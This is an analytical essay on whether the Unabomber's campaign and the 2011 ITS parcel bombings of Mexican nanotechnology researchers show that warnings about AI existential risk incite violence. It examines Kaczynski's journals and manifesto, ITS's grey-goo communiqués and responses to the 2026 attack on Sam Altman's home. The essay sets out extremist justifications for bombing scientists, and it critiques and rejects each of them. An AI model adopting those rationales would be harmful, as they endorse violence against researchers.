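# The Unabomber and the Mexican nanotechnology bombings as precedents in the debate over AI-risk extremism

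## What commentators argue from the two cases

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The researchers and campaigners who warn of it mostly ask for laws, treaties and slower development. Anti-technology extremism, by contrast, is the belief that modern technology as a whole threatens humanity and that people must destroy it, by violence if necessary. Some commentators fear that talk of AI catastrophe will lead a few listeners to violence, and they cite the Unabomber and the Mexican nanotechnology bombings as precedents.

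Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whom the press called the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in bombings from 1978 to 1995. In September 1995 the Washington Post published his 35,000-word manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", in which he called for the destruction of industrial civilisation. In the later case, a Mexican group called Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS, roughly "Individuals Tending Towards the Wild") sent bombs to nanotechnology researchers in 2011. In the communiqués claiming and explaining its attacks, ITS raised the prospect of "grey goo", an imagined disaster in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the living world.

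The debate over these cases intensified in April 2026, after a firebomb attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Two days later Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers" to "take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). In the same post, quoted more fully in Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, Krishnan called the attack the "logical outcome" of the message of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Other people on X pointed out that AI executives had often issued similar warnings. Altman asked everyone to calm down, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had inflamed the debate in the first place.

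Tinline (2026), in *The Unabomber was a monster*, noted that a new Netflix film about Kaczynski came out just as he was gaining admirers on both the left and the right. One of his letters went viral in November 2026, when an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, because he had predicted in it that AI would end human-centred mathematics.

### The argument and the claims inside it

Put in steps, the argument from precedent runs roughly like this:

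1. Someone who believes that a technology is about to destroy humanity can come to see an attack on its makers as self-defence.
2. Kaczynski and ITS held beliefs of this kind, and both attacked researchers.
3. People who warn of AI existential risk tell a similar story.
4. So their warnings may lead some listeners to similar acts.

The conclusion is modest ("may") and hard to deny as worded. But the step about Kaczynski and ITS is weaker than it looks, because a bomber's published writings don't prove why he bombed. People who accept the conclusion also often assert much more than it contains.

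Commentators may mean that a doom story affects whom an attacker chooses (the targeting claim). For example, a man who was going to hurt somebody anyway picks an AI executive because he has read that AI executives are about to get everyone killed. The frequency claim is bigger. It holds that the story leads people to commit violence who otherwise wouldn't have, so the total number of attacks rises. A document in a suspect's pocket can support the targeting claim, but it is almost no evidence about frequency. Assessing frequency requires a base rate, which is how often violence occurs among all the people who hold the belief.

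The third claim, about responsibility, is that those who give the warnings share the blame for attacks and should soften their language. This is a moral claim, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Informing the public of a real and large danger might be worth some added risk of violence, but even a slight risk is too much if the danger is imaginary. The responsibility claim therefore depends partly on whether the warnings are true, and the bombings of 1985 and 2011 can't show whether they are.

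### Who draws the comparison

An early example came from Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, which cast Kaczynski as an AI doomer after his death in 2023. It highlighted a neglected part of his manifesto in which he imagined human-level AI. In one scenario, people come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicide for civilisation. In another, a small elite keeps control of the machines and reduces everyone else to "the status of domestic animals". The newsletter argued that halting technology is almost never the answer, and that heavy regulation of AI would make control by a small elite more likely.

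The article supports the third step, the likeness between the stories, but does not claim that warnings cause violence. Even the likeness is partial. Kaczynski's AI scenarios are mostly about dependence, elite power and the loss of purpose, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a superhuman machine would kill everyone. The remedies also differ. Kaczynski wanted to get rid of the whole industrial system, but one reader commented under the article that society could pause AI and still carry on with fusion reactors and organ printing.

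Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes the fullest case for a causal link in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). She argued in July that a sense of looming apocalypse makes people more tolerant of risk and more willing to support extreme acts. She cited Kaczynski, who justified his bombs by the disaster he foresaw, and drew parallels with the Islamic State and with white supremacist "accelerationists", who try to hasten the collapse of the present order. These parallels are looser than she allows, because the Islamic State's leaders ordered killings as well as preaching the end of days, while the best-known people who warn about AI condemn violence. Abrams also placed industry leaders, including Altman and Elon Musk, foremost among those spreading the apocalyptic story. She wants them to be transparent about risk while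 avoiding "doomerism", which is sensible advice for a speaker who has been exaggerating. It gives little help to someone who sincerely thinks extinction is likely, because that person can't be transparent about the risk without sounding apocalyptic.

She returned to the subject in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology in November 2026. She called Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism and cited a study reporting a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. The study bears on the frequency claim more directly than any historical parallel does. But telling a surveyor that violence is acceptable is very different from committing it, and the association does not show whether the fear or the support for violence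 came first.

Wes Martin made the case more bluntly in May in *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, published by RealClearMarkets. He likened the man accused of attacking Altman's home to the Unabomber and asked for less doom rhetoric. He also wrote that the suspect's alleged manifesto borrowed the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" from an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but said that Amodei bears no responsibility. It is hard to see why a borrowed prediction of extinction would make Yudkowsky responsible if a borrowed phrase does not implicate Amodei.

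The most recent contribution is Sagar (2026), *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, from late November. It warns that something has gone badly wrong with a worldview if it is "only a few premises away from that of the Unabomber". This is a fair prompt to self-examination but a weak test, because a single premise, such as "killing people is permissible", can make the whole difference. Sagar's main example is Luigi Mangione, charged with shooting a health insurance executive in December 2024, who had reviewed Kaczynski's ideas online and complained in a private journal that Kaczynski killed too indiscriminately. Sagar concedes that nobody will probably ever know how much Kaczynski influenced him. If the influence was strong, the example is awkward for the targeting claim, since an admirer of the most famous anti-technology bomber is accused of killing an insurance executive.

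Commentators draw mostly on Kaczynski. Pessimists Archive, Martin, and Abrams in her July essay all discuss him, and none of them mentions ITS. That is a little odd, because the Mexican case is in some ways the closer match to AI-risk extremism. ITS targeted researchers in one new field and feared a runaway technology that did not yet exist.

### Blaming the evangelists

Other researchers think the talk of doom is only part of the problem. At a Washington panel in July 2026, reported by The National, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada blamed "AI evangelism", the habit among executives of describing AI as inevitable and certain to change everything. On his account, such claims, together with the prospect of mass unemployment, leave some people feeling that they have no recourse except violence. This feeling is closer to helplessness than to self-defence, and quieter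 language from campaigners would do nothing to cure it. Giving people some say might help, and Veilleux-Lepage defended New York's moratorium on new data centres in that spirit. Like Abrams, he described a plausible mechanism but offered no measurement of it.

Mauro Lubrano, who sat on the same panel and wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, also takes the precedents seriously. He said that being an anti-technology extremist without dealing with Kaczynski "is like being a communist without dealing with Marx". But he draws a different practical lesson from Krishnan's. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) warns against securitisation, which means treating a political concern as a security threat to be met with policing and surveillance. He counts fear of AI existential risk among the genuine concerns that many lawful, non-violent people hold. He argues that governments and companies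 should engage with these people, because condemning or repressing them could deepen the grievance and confirm what the most radical factions already say.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a similar warning that draws a parallel with the nineteenth-century Luddites, who first sought negotiation and regulation. Some turned to breaking machines only after repeated failure. Abrams takes a similar position. In a June article summarised by Tech Policy Press (2026), she opposed treating all resistance to data centres as a national security threat.

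Lubrano, by contrast, warns that repression may produce more attacks. He acknowledges that anti-technology attacks are hard to count. Scholars have no comprehensive global database of them, and he says existing records often misclassify them.

### Does belief in doom commit anyone to violence?

Some critics argue from logic rather than psychology. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* argues in utilitarian terms that larger harms justify more extreme responses, so a consistent utilitarian who gives extinction even a modest probability must at some point regard patience as a moral failure, once petitions have failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, collected cruder versions from social media, often taunts that campaigners would be violent if they believed what they say, so their nonviolence shows they are cowards or frauds. He observes that this leaves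 campaigners no acceptable answer, because violence would make them monsters and restraint is taken as proof that nobody need listen to them.

To get from "AI will probably kill everyone" to "I should attack someone", a person needs two further beliefs: that the attack would make the catastrophe less likely, and that it would be permissible if it did. Each reply denies one of these beliefs, and denying the first is a different argument from denying the second.

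Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence would not work because of how the AI industry operates. If the head of a laboratory tried to close it, the owners would replace him. If a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips. Partial successes would not add up either, as they do for a campaigner who stops one coal plant and keeps that much carbon out of the air. Halting 5% of AI research, he writes, would not mean 5% fewer deaths, just the same end slightly later. An international ban with the specialised chips under supervision could help, but no lone attacker can bring that about. Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz, likewise says that high stakes "don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

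A reader objected under Yudkowsky's essay that an attacker may hope only to gain time. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against that hope because he concedes a slight delay, so he has to rely on his further point that violence loses the movement public sympathy. According to The AI Daily Brief, David Krueger, another AI safety researcher, has likewise argued that terrorism would discredit the movement and justify crackdowns on dissent. Both men are more confident of a backlash than the evidence warrants. One commenter who had reviewed the research on protest was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire.

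Critics also say that Yudkowsky has already endorsed violence, because in 2023 he wrote in TIME that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He answers that lawful force is different because people can predict it and avoid it by obeying known rules, which nobody can do with a vigilante. Another reader pointed out that states can be capricious too and that Parliament had the better claim to legality against Charles I. This is a real problem for the general theory, but not much of one here, because the proposal is a published treaty and the alternative is a firebombing by an individual.

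The argument that violence fails does not address the suspicion that the movement's restraint is merely tactical, because that objection would lapse if violence succeeded. The AI Daily Brief reports that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, compared the movement's condemnations to a "this is not financial advice" disclaimer. A moral objection to violence does address the suspicion. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, states in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that it rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they are unhelpful. Mowshowitz writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". Yudkowsky explains that he leads with the practical argument because an appeal to the campaigners' morals would persuade only some listeners, while "It would not work" is an answer to everyone.

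Conduct is better evidence than moral statements, which a sceptic can also call tactical. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US expelled two men in a dispute over illegal civil disobedience, and that they later founded the group Stop AI. When one of them, Sam Kirchner, disappeared in November 2025 after allegedly threatening OpenAI staff, Stop AI alerted security at the major AI companies, according to a statement reposted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. In *You can't trust violence*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong describes personally phoning the companies with the same warning. People who secretly hoped for an attack would be unlikely to give such warnings. It is unclear whether expulsion made Kirchner any less dangerous.

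### Who should change their language

The responsibility claim does not depend on whether campaigners are sincere, so the replies to it are of a different kind. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders must ask their followers to behave, but holds that no one can reasonably ask much more of a civic movement. He rejects the label "stochastic terrorism", the idea that speakers are to blame when their words make violence by some unknown listener statistically likely. He argues that this standard would let any unstable person shut down discussion of a whole subject. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) goes further and disputes the frequency claim, arguing that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. That could well be true, but neither PauseAI nor its accusers offer figures to support their positions.

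Some people in AI safety also concede part of the charge. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told reporters that blaming the community was wrong, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a licence for extreme action, so the work of preventing radicalisation must be ongoing. Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, has argued that activism by non-experts risks violent outbreaks and now adds little, because experts are already speaking. Mowshowitz would keep the activism but change some of its language. He asks campaigners to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they think the description is accurate, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He would not ask people who believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence to soften that prediction.

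## What Kaczynski's papers show about his motives

The argument from precedent rests on the assumption that Kaczynski attacked people because he foresaw a catastrophe. His private papers are the best way to check this assumption. Federal agents found 40,000 pages of journals in his Montana cabin, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*.

Kaczynski's first known bomb exploded at a Chicago university in 1978. He was responsible for 16 bombs over 17 years, according to an FBI summary reported by KIRO 7. He put one on an aircraft, left others in university buildings and by computer stores, and mailed others to professors, businesses and executives. In June 1995 he sent his manifesto to the New York Times and the Washington Post under the name "FC", for Freedom Club (he was its only member), and threatened to kill again unless one of them printed it. The FBI advised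 publication in the hope of identifying the author, as the philosopher Ole Martin Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019). After the manifesto was published, Kaczynski's brother recognised the style, and agents arrested Kaczynski on 3 April 1996. He pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide why he did it. He received four consecutive life sentences plus 30 years, according to the National Archives' *Insight into the Unabomber Case from the Files of its Lead Prosecutor* (2023).

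### The argument of the manifesto

Kaczynski (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, bases his argument on psychology rather than on any future disaster. He claims that people need the "power process": a goal, a serious effort to reach it, and success at least some of the time. Most people also need autonomy, which means directing that effort themselves, alone or in a small group. In his account, people in primitive societies met all these needs through the work of staying alive, but industrial society leaves too few goals that are difficult but achievable. He argues that anyone obedient enough to hold a job gets food and shelter with little effort, while threats such as a nuclear accident are beyond any individual's control.

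Kaczynski uses the term "surrogate activities" for goals that people set up merely to have something to work towards. His test is whether someone who had to spend their days on varied and interesting work just to survive would still feel seriously deprived without the goal. He concludes that marine biology was a surrogate activity for Emperor Hirohito, who would not have missed it. He puts most scientific research in this class, which lets him dismiss scientists' talk of benefiting humanity as self-deception. The test is very loose, though, because most of what people do beyond feeding themselves and finding a partner would count as a surrogate activity.

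Kaczynski uses "oversocialization" to mean moral training so thorough that a person feels guilty about ordinary hostile thoughts and cannot really rebel. He applies the term mainly to left-wing activists, who in his view only ask society to live up to its existing values. He lists nonviolence among those values, which lets him dismiss anyone who objects to killing as oversocialized.

Kaczynski then argues that nobody can reform the system. Modern medicine depends on chemistry, computing and a rich economy, he says, so people can't keep the good parts of technology and drop the rest. Each new device looks attractive on its own, but people can lose the choice to do without it. Cars began as an option, for example, but cities spread out around them until most people needed one. He argues that laws restraining technology eventually lapse, while societies almost never give up a machine they have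 come to rely on. He concludes that the only way out is a revolution against industry itself. He allows that it might not be violent, but he wants the factories destroyed and the technical books burned. He also writes that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression on the public.

Kaczynski's claim that technology is all one system is the weakest part of his argument. Medicine needs chemistry, but chemistry doesn't need every product that chemists could make. This claim is also where he differs most from today's AI campaigners. He thought it would be much easier to overthrow the whole technological system than to put permanent restraints on any one branch of it, which is what PauseAI and Yudkowsky ask for.

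### The passages on intelligent machines

Pessimists Archive called Kaczynski an AI doomer because of paragraphs 171 to 178 of his manifesto. There he supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. He declines to guess what the machines would do if they made all the decisions. He expects people to lose control gradually, handing over one decision after another because the machines decide better. He doesn't expect people to hand over power deliberately or the machines to seize it. If humans keep control, he expects a tiny elite to hold it and everyone else to be superfluous. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest, a humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out, and a soft-hearted one would keep them fed, healthy and occupied with hobbies. He also considers what happens if AI fails, in which case workers would need ever more training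 and have to be ever more docile. In a mixed case, machines take over most of the important work and people do trivial jobs such as shining each other's shoes.

*Industrial Society and Its Future* does discuss extinction, but not extinction caused by machines. In one scenario, an elite kills the rest of humanity and survives. Kaczynski also predicts that within a few centuries genetic engineering will have changed humans and other organisms beyond recognition. Otherwise, he objects to the loss of freedom and purpose. The clearest sign that this loss troubled him more than extinction is his contempt for the scenario in which a soft-hearted elite lets everyone else live. People in that scenario may well be happy, and someone who mainly feared the death of humanity would be relieved by it. Kaczynski also accepts that a sudden collapse of industry would kill many people, and he defends it on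 the ground that freedom and dignity matter more than a long life.

Kaczynski's later writing puts more emphasis on human extinction. In a 2018 letter he spoke of getting rid of the technological system "before it gets rid of us". Moen finds that *Anti-Tech Revolution*, which Kaczynski published from prison in 2016, treats eradication as one of two likely outcomes. Commentators who see him as an AI doomer therefore have some basis for it, but what he wrote in prison is poor evidence of why he started bombing in 1978.

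Kaczynski's passages about machines also troubled the computer scientist Bill Joy, who quoted them in his 2000 Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy called the bombings murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning.

### Revenge, illness or hatred

In 1995 outsiders had only the manifesto to go on. For *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), Sean Fleming, a research fellow at the University of Nottingham, studied Kaczynski's private papers in two archives. The Labadie Collection at the University of Michigan has decades of prison letters and copies of much of what the FBI took from the cabin, including journals, drafts and unpublished essays. Pennsylvania Western University has further writings, which a former FBI agent donated and the university opened to researchers in 2021. Fleming asked where Kaczynski got each idea and how it fitted with his other ideas. He calls the method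 "forensic" because he discounts a shared phrase as evidence of a source until a letter, a note or a citation supports it.

He traces the critique of technology mainly to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and the ideas of the power process and surrogate activities to the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. "Oversocialization" seems to come from the biologist René Dubos. All four were well-known academics with large readerships. Stephen Hayward points out in an essay excerpted in Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical.

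The most important document on Kaczynski's motives is a journal entry of 6 April 1971, seven years before the first bomb. He wrote that his motive was "simply personal revenge", that he did not expect to accomplish anything, and that he did not claim to be acting for the good of the human race. Prosecutors quoted this in their 1998 sentencing memorandum as proof that his ideology was a cover for hatred. Fleming points out that later in the entry Kaczynski says he would like revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" and predicts that people will wrongly deny that he hates what is happening to freedom. Fleming adds that Kaczynski thought everyone's politics had a selfish root. In 1985 he wrote that anybody who takes great risks over a social issue has some powerful personal motive. Given that view, he could call his revenge personal and still consider it political.

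This is convincing, but it doesn't help those who cite Kaczynski as a precedent for AI-risk extremism. The entry is about freedom that he thought people were already losing, and he expected no good to come of what he planned. Someone who attacks in self-defence against a coming disaster must believe the attack might avert it. By 1995 Kaczynski did have a revolutionary programme, but nobody can now tell whether it had become his real motive or was only a respectable cover for the old one.

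Everyone in the courtroom had a reason to promote a particular account of Kaczynski's motives. With the government seeking the death penalty, his lawyers told prosecutors that he had paranoid schizophrenia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaczynski Has Schizophrenia, Defense Claims*. He objected vehemently. Prosecutors described an 18-year scheme to, in his words, "kill someone I hate". At sentencing he told the court that the memorandum on revenge was false and meant to discredit him, the Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Unabomber Gets 4 Life Sentences* reported. Even his journals are not quite private, since he predicted in one entry that the press would speculate about his motives and portray him as "a sickie", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Kaczynski Wrote of Plans to Kill, U.S. Says* (1997).

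Fleming is probably too dismissive of the possibility that Kaczynski was mentally ill. He accepts that Kaczynski sought help for depression, anxiety and insomnia but sees little evidence of delusions, and he relies on the legal scholar Michael Mello, who called Kaczynski "chillingly sane". Mello (2000) had been Kaczynski's informal adviser until June 1999, so he was hardly neutral. Fleming also attributes a provisional diagnosis of schizophrenia to a defence psychiatrist, but the report he cites is by Sally Johnson, a prison psychiatrist whom the court appointed, as Franklin notes in *Competency*. Another psychiatrist, Halleck, who worked from the writings without meeting Kaczynski, told Psychiatric News that everyone who saw Kaczynski diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. Still, Johnson found him competent to stand trial, and Halleck thought Kaczynski knew his acts were illegal. Kaczynski could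 have been ill and still have chosen his victims for political reasons.

Fleming concludes that psychology may help to explain why Kaczynski turned violent, but that ideology is needed to explain why he attacked scientists and executives rather than government officials or people he had private quarrels with. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber Psychiatric Report Released*, Johnson wrote in her report that Kaczynski dated a turning point in his life to 1966, when he left a psychiatrist's office without daring to say why he had come and began to think about killing the psychiatrist and anyone else he hated. His earliest known writing about wild nature, a letter to the Wilderness Society, dates from 1969. The wish to kill therefore seems to have come before the ideology, or at least before he wrote any of it down, which fits Fleming's account.

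If so, Kaczynski's case supports the targeting claim but provides very little support for the frequency claim. Ideology explains even his targets only roughly, since a bomb on an aircraft threatens passengers indiscriminately.

### Blaming the environmentalists

Commentators have already blamed one movement for its resemblance to Kaczynski. By Fleming's account, the dispute began with the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, carried out by Timothy McVeigh, an anti-government extremist. The left held Republicans and the National Rifle Association responsible. When Kaczynski's manifesto came out that September, the right retaliated by blaming environmentalists. Tony Snow, a Fox News host and former speechwriter for George H. W. Bush, said the most striking thing about the manifesto was how much it sounded like *Earth in the Balance*, a book by the vice president, Al Gore. The association persisted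 two decades later, when Barnett's *20 Years Later* described Kaczynski's worldview as "anti-technology, pro-environment".

Kaczynski shared some vocabulary with the radical environmentalists of the 1980s, who also set "wild nature" against "industrial society". Some critics think he added nature to the manifesto to win supporters, but Fleming shows that he had cared about wildness since at least 1969 and took his idea of it from the environmental historian Roderick Nash. His view of nature was still very different from that of Earth First!, a group notorious for sabotaging logging operations, whose members tended to see nature as a harmonious whole in which all life is sacred, while he saw a violent struggle for survival. He conceded in the manifesto that a rational plan might one day solve environmental problems, but he would have wanted to destroy industry anyway.

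The dates are stronger evidence against the commentators' account. Kaczynski said in a 2008 letter that he first heard of Earth First! in about 1987, nine years into his campaign. That is only his own recollection, and he liked to keep his distance from environmentalists. But an error of a few years would matter little, because Earth First! was founded in 1980, two years after the first bomb, and he had set down many of the manifesto's core ideas in a 1972 essay.

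Kaczynski read the *Earth First! Journal* and another radical environmentalist paper, *Live Wild or Die*, and he apparently used information from the latter to choose some of his targets. The movement's literature may have affected whom he hurt, though it can't have started his bombing campaign. He also tried to use the movement for his own ends. In the 1970s he wrote to Friends of the Earth in the hope of meeting people who shared his hatred of technology. He later drafted advice that Earth First! give half its journal to subjects such as genetic engineering and computers. A reader who found similar phrases in his writing and the movement's could easily have misjudged which had influenced the other.

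### From criticism to killing

Plenty of people have shared Kaczynski's complaints without hurting anyone, so he must have believed something more. Moen works from the published texts and looks for premises that Kaczynski needs but never defends. Four of them do most of the work:

1. The harms that technology causes count heavily, while the harms it prevents hardly count at all.
2. Nothing that industrial society offers has real value, because industrial society is offering it.
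3. Unless people return to pre-industrial life, the only possible futures are eradication and a comfortable captivity like that in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.
4. Both futures are so bad that avoiding them is worth any cost.

Kaczynski's double standard about harms is clearest in his writing on disease. He says primitive man could accept the risk of disease stoically. Moen asks why an office worker can't be equally stoical about bureaucracy. Kaczynski's answer is that disease is nobody's fault, whereas other people impose the harms of technology. This distinction has some merit, since most of us resent being pushed around more than bad weather. But it isn't nearly enough to outweigh technology's benefits, which include a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century.

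Kaczynski's theory is impossible to refute because it holds that industrial society spoils whatever it offers. He admits that the law lets people live in the wild, as he did, but says the opportunity is worthless because society granted it. By that reasoning, no reform could count in industry's favour. His forecast of only two possible futures also conflicts with his own view of history. He argued in 2016 that no society can predict its own behaviour over any considerable time, so he had no basis for ruling out good outcomes.

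As for "any cost", the revolution would have to shut down industry in every country at roughly the same time, because Kaczynski believed that countries that kept their technology would gain the advantage. Moen doubts that Kaczynski expected this to work. He thinks Kaczynski didn't need it to, because he saw nothing of value in industrial life and so had nothing to lose by fighting it. Moen doesn't discuss the 1971 journal entry, but it fits his guess well.

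These premises lead to revolution, but wanting a revolution does not fully explain mailing a bomb to a professor. Kaczynski also had to believe that killing would help and that he was entitled to kill. His remark about publicity addresses the first belief. The threat of more killing did get his essay published, but it also got him caught, and a text he submitted in 1995 can hardly explain bombs from the 1970s. On the second belief, Fleming quotes letters in which Kaczynski treats violence as a natural part of human life. Those letters date from 1985 and 2003, so they may be excuses he found afterwards. Moen hopes that exposing bad philosophy can discourage terrorists better than condemnation does, but this would probably have come too late for Kaczynski, who wanted revenge before he had most of his philosophy.

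Moen also compares him with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has argued that AI could wipe out humanity. Bostrom shares Kaczynski's worry about a technological arms race, but he values technology's benefits, thinks a very good future is possible, and recommends research, stronger institutions and international cooperation. He does not accept the first three premises. The fourth is harder to reject, because a person convinced that AI will kill everyone can conclude that he has nothing to lose without sharing Kaczynski's odd views about disease or the woods. Moen's criticism of those views would give such a person no reason to refrain from violence.

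## What the Mexican bombers said and did

ITS looks more like the attacker commentators fear. In 2011 it published long warnings about extinction caused by machines and named its sources, some of whom were prominent technologists.

### The bombs of 2011

The first ITS bomb, addressed to the head of engineering and nanotechnology, arrived at the Polytechnic University of the Valley of Mexico, in Tultitlán, in April 2011. Phillips (2012) reported in *Armed Resistance*, an investigation for the journal Nature, that it wounded a security guard instead. Early accounts differ. The physicist Gerardo Herrera Corral (2011) wrote that the April device did not explode, while Fox News' *Anti-tech group claims Mexico bombs* put the injury in May and called it minor. Phillips is probably right, since ITS later wrote that its first attack had wounded a guard. In May the group sent a second device to the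 same university, but it never went off.

The worst attack came on 8 August, at the State of Mexico campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology, known as Monterrey Tec. ITS had addressed the parcel to Gerardo's brother Armando, a computer scientist who ran the university's technology-transfer centre. The explosion burned his legs and burst an eardrum. His colleague Alejandro Aceves López, a robotics researcher, took most of the blast in the chest, and metal pierced his lung. A year later he still had a fragment near his heart that doctors could not remove. Police said a full explosion could have destroyed the building and killed dozens of people.

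The state's attorney general at first suspected a criminal gang or a disgruntled student, according to Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025). The next day ITS claimed the bombing in a 5,500-word communiqué, which listed five more researchers at Monterrey Tec and six other universities as possible targets. The claim is credible because police found a charred text signed by ITS at the scene, and prosecutors told reporters that the communiqué matched evidence they had not made public.

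Neither of the injured men was a nanotechnologist. ITS chose Armando Herrera for his post at a university that it thought had committed everything to nanotechnology. It was also pleased to have hurt the other man, a robotics expert.

Phillips lists three more devices from later that year. Security checks caught one meant for a nanotechnology researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). Someone at Greenpeace Mexico, which ITS considered too soft, found another before it went off. In December, the third burned a teacher's hand at the Polytechnic University of Pachuca. By Phillips's count, ITS sent six devices in 2011, three of which exploded, injuring four people and killing nobody.

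At least ten campuses also received bomb threats, though it is unclear whether ITS or copycats made them. Monterrey Tec brought in sniffer dogs, and the University of the Americas in Puebla began escorting visitors to their appointments. Hugo Aboites, an education specialist in Mexico City, warned that such precautions could create "institutionalized fear". Armando Herrera moved to another post and would not discuss the attack, but the researchers Phillips interviewed said they would carry on. The attacks do not seem to have slowed the field down, since enrolment in nanotechnology courses across Mexico rose from 500 in 2011 to 800 in 2012.

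### Claimed attacks and one conviction

After the first bombs, it is much harder to tell what ITS did, because it began claiming incidents that investigators attributed to other people or causes. It claimed the shooting of a UNAM researcher in November 2011, which the authorities attributed to a criminal gang. In 2016 it claimed the killing of a UNAM chemistry employee, but investigators concluded that he had died in an argument with a co-worker. It also claimed a fire at a timber yard that officials blamed on an electrical fault.

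Fleming, quoted in UnHerd, notes that ITS and its offshoots have claimed attacks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* adds that the group has falsely claimed several murders in the United States, so a count of attacks based on its communiqués would be far too high.

A Chilean court convicted Camilo Gajardo of sending a parcel bomb to Óscar Landerretche, a former head of the state copper company Codelco, and found that he had planted another device meant for the president of the Santiago metro, according to the verdict published by the Poder Judicial de Chile. *El lobo solitario*, an account of the case held by the University of Chile, reports that the parcels bore the initials ITS but presents Gajardo as a lone wolf. His targets ran a mining company and a railway, so the case has little to do with nanotechnology.

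Mexican courts appear to have convicted nobody for the 2011 bombs. ITS may have been one person posing as several, a possibility raised by the Chronicle of Higher Education, according to Physics Today's *Unabomber copycat bomb injures Mexican scientists* (2011). Mexican intelligence officials thought the bombers were mostly young and well educated, partly because they cited English texts that probably had no Spanish translation. Without a suspect, researchers have nothing like Kaczynski's journals to study, only what ITS chose to publish.

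### Grey goo and the other fears

Grey goo is what might result if tiny self-copying machines escaped human control. The idea comes from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book in which the engineer Eric Drexler imagined building things molecule by molecule. Even a small object contains an enormous number of molecules, so the work would need an enormous number of tiny machines, and Drexler proposed machines that copy themselves. He supposed that each copy takes a thousand seconds to make. At that rate, one machine would become more than 68 billion after ten hours and 36 doublings, and in less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth.

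In August 2011 ITS quoted this arithmetic up to the point where the machines exceed the mass of the Sun and all the planets. Drexler was describing a machine in a bottle of chemicals, and ITS left out the end of his sentence, where he added that the bottle would have run dry long before. ITS also quoted a more serious warning from the same book, that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and turn the biosphere to dust within days.

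Some of the group's other worries were closer to ordinary ones. ITS feared the effects of inhaling nanoparticles, and consumer advocates were already questioning the safety of nanoparticles in cosmetics. ITS went well beyond those advocates when it predicted that modified viruses would contaminate the whole world through war or a laboratory error.

ITS wrote less about artificial intelligence. Herrera Corral summarised its statements as predicting a world dominated by self-aware machines, and the grey goo passage ends with intelligent nanomachines ruling what is left of the Earth. The communiqué also lists the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, as an ally of the investor Peter Thiel in his plans for AI and longer lives. ITS saw the institute as part of the enemy, although it was already studying the dangers of advanced AI and was the organisation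 closest to today's AI-risk campaigners.

### From Kaczynski to Joy and back

The communiqué is also the last step in a chain of quotation that began with Kaczynski. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil reproduced Kaczynski's passage on intelligent machines in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy, who dated his unease about technology to the day he met Kurzweil in 1998, read the passage in an advance copy and quoted it in his Wired essay. ITS then quoted Joy in its communiqué.

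The originals show that ITS took two things from Joy, neither of them the passage on machines. The first was his warning that robots, engineered organisms and nanorobots can all reproduce, so a laboratory accident could end in grey goo. The second was his opinion of Kaczynski. ITS reproduced Joy's condemnation of the killings along with his admission that Kaczynski's reasoning deserved attention. Joy had limited that admission to "this single passage", but the limit is missing from the English translation of the communiqué, so he seems to approve of Kaczynski's reasoning in general. The group gives its own verdict immediately afterwards, which Americas Quarterly's *Rogue Group Attacks Nanotechnology in Mexico* translates as "No matter what they say, Ted Kaczynski was right."

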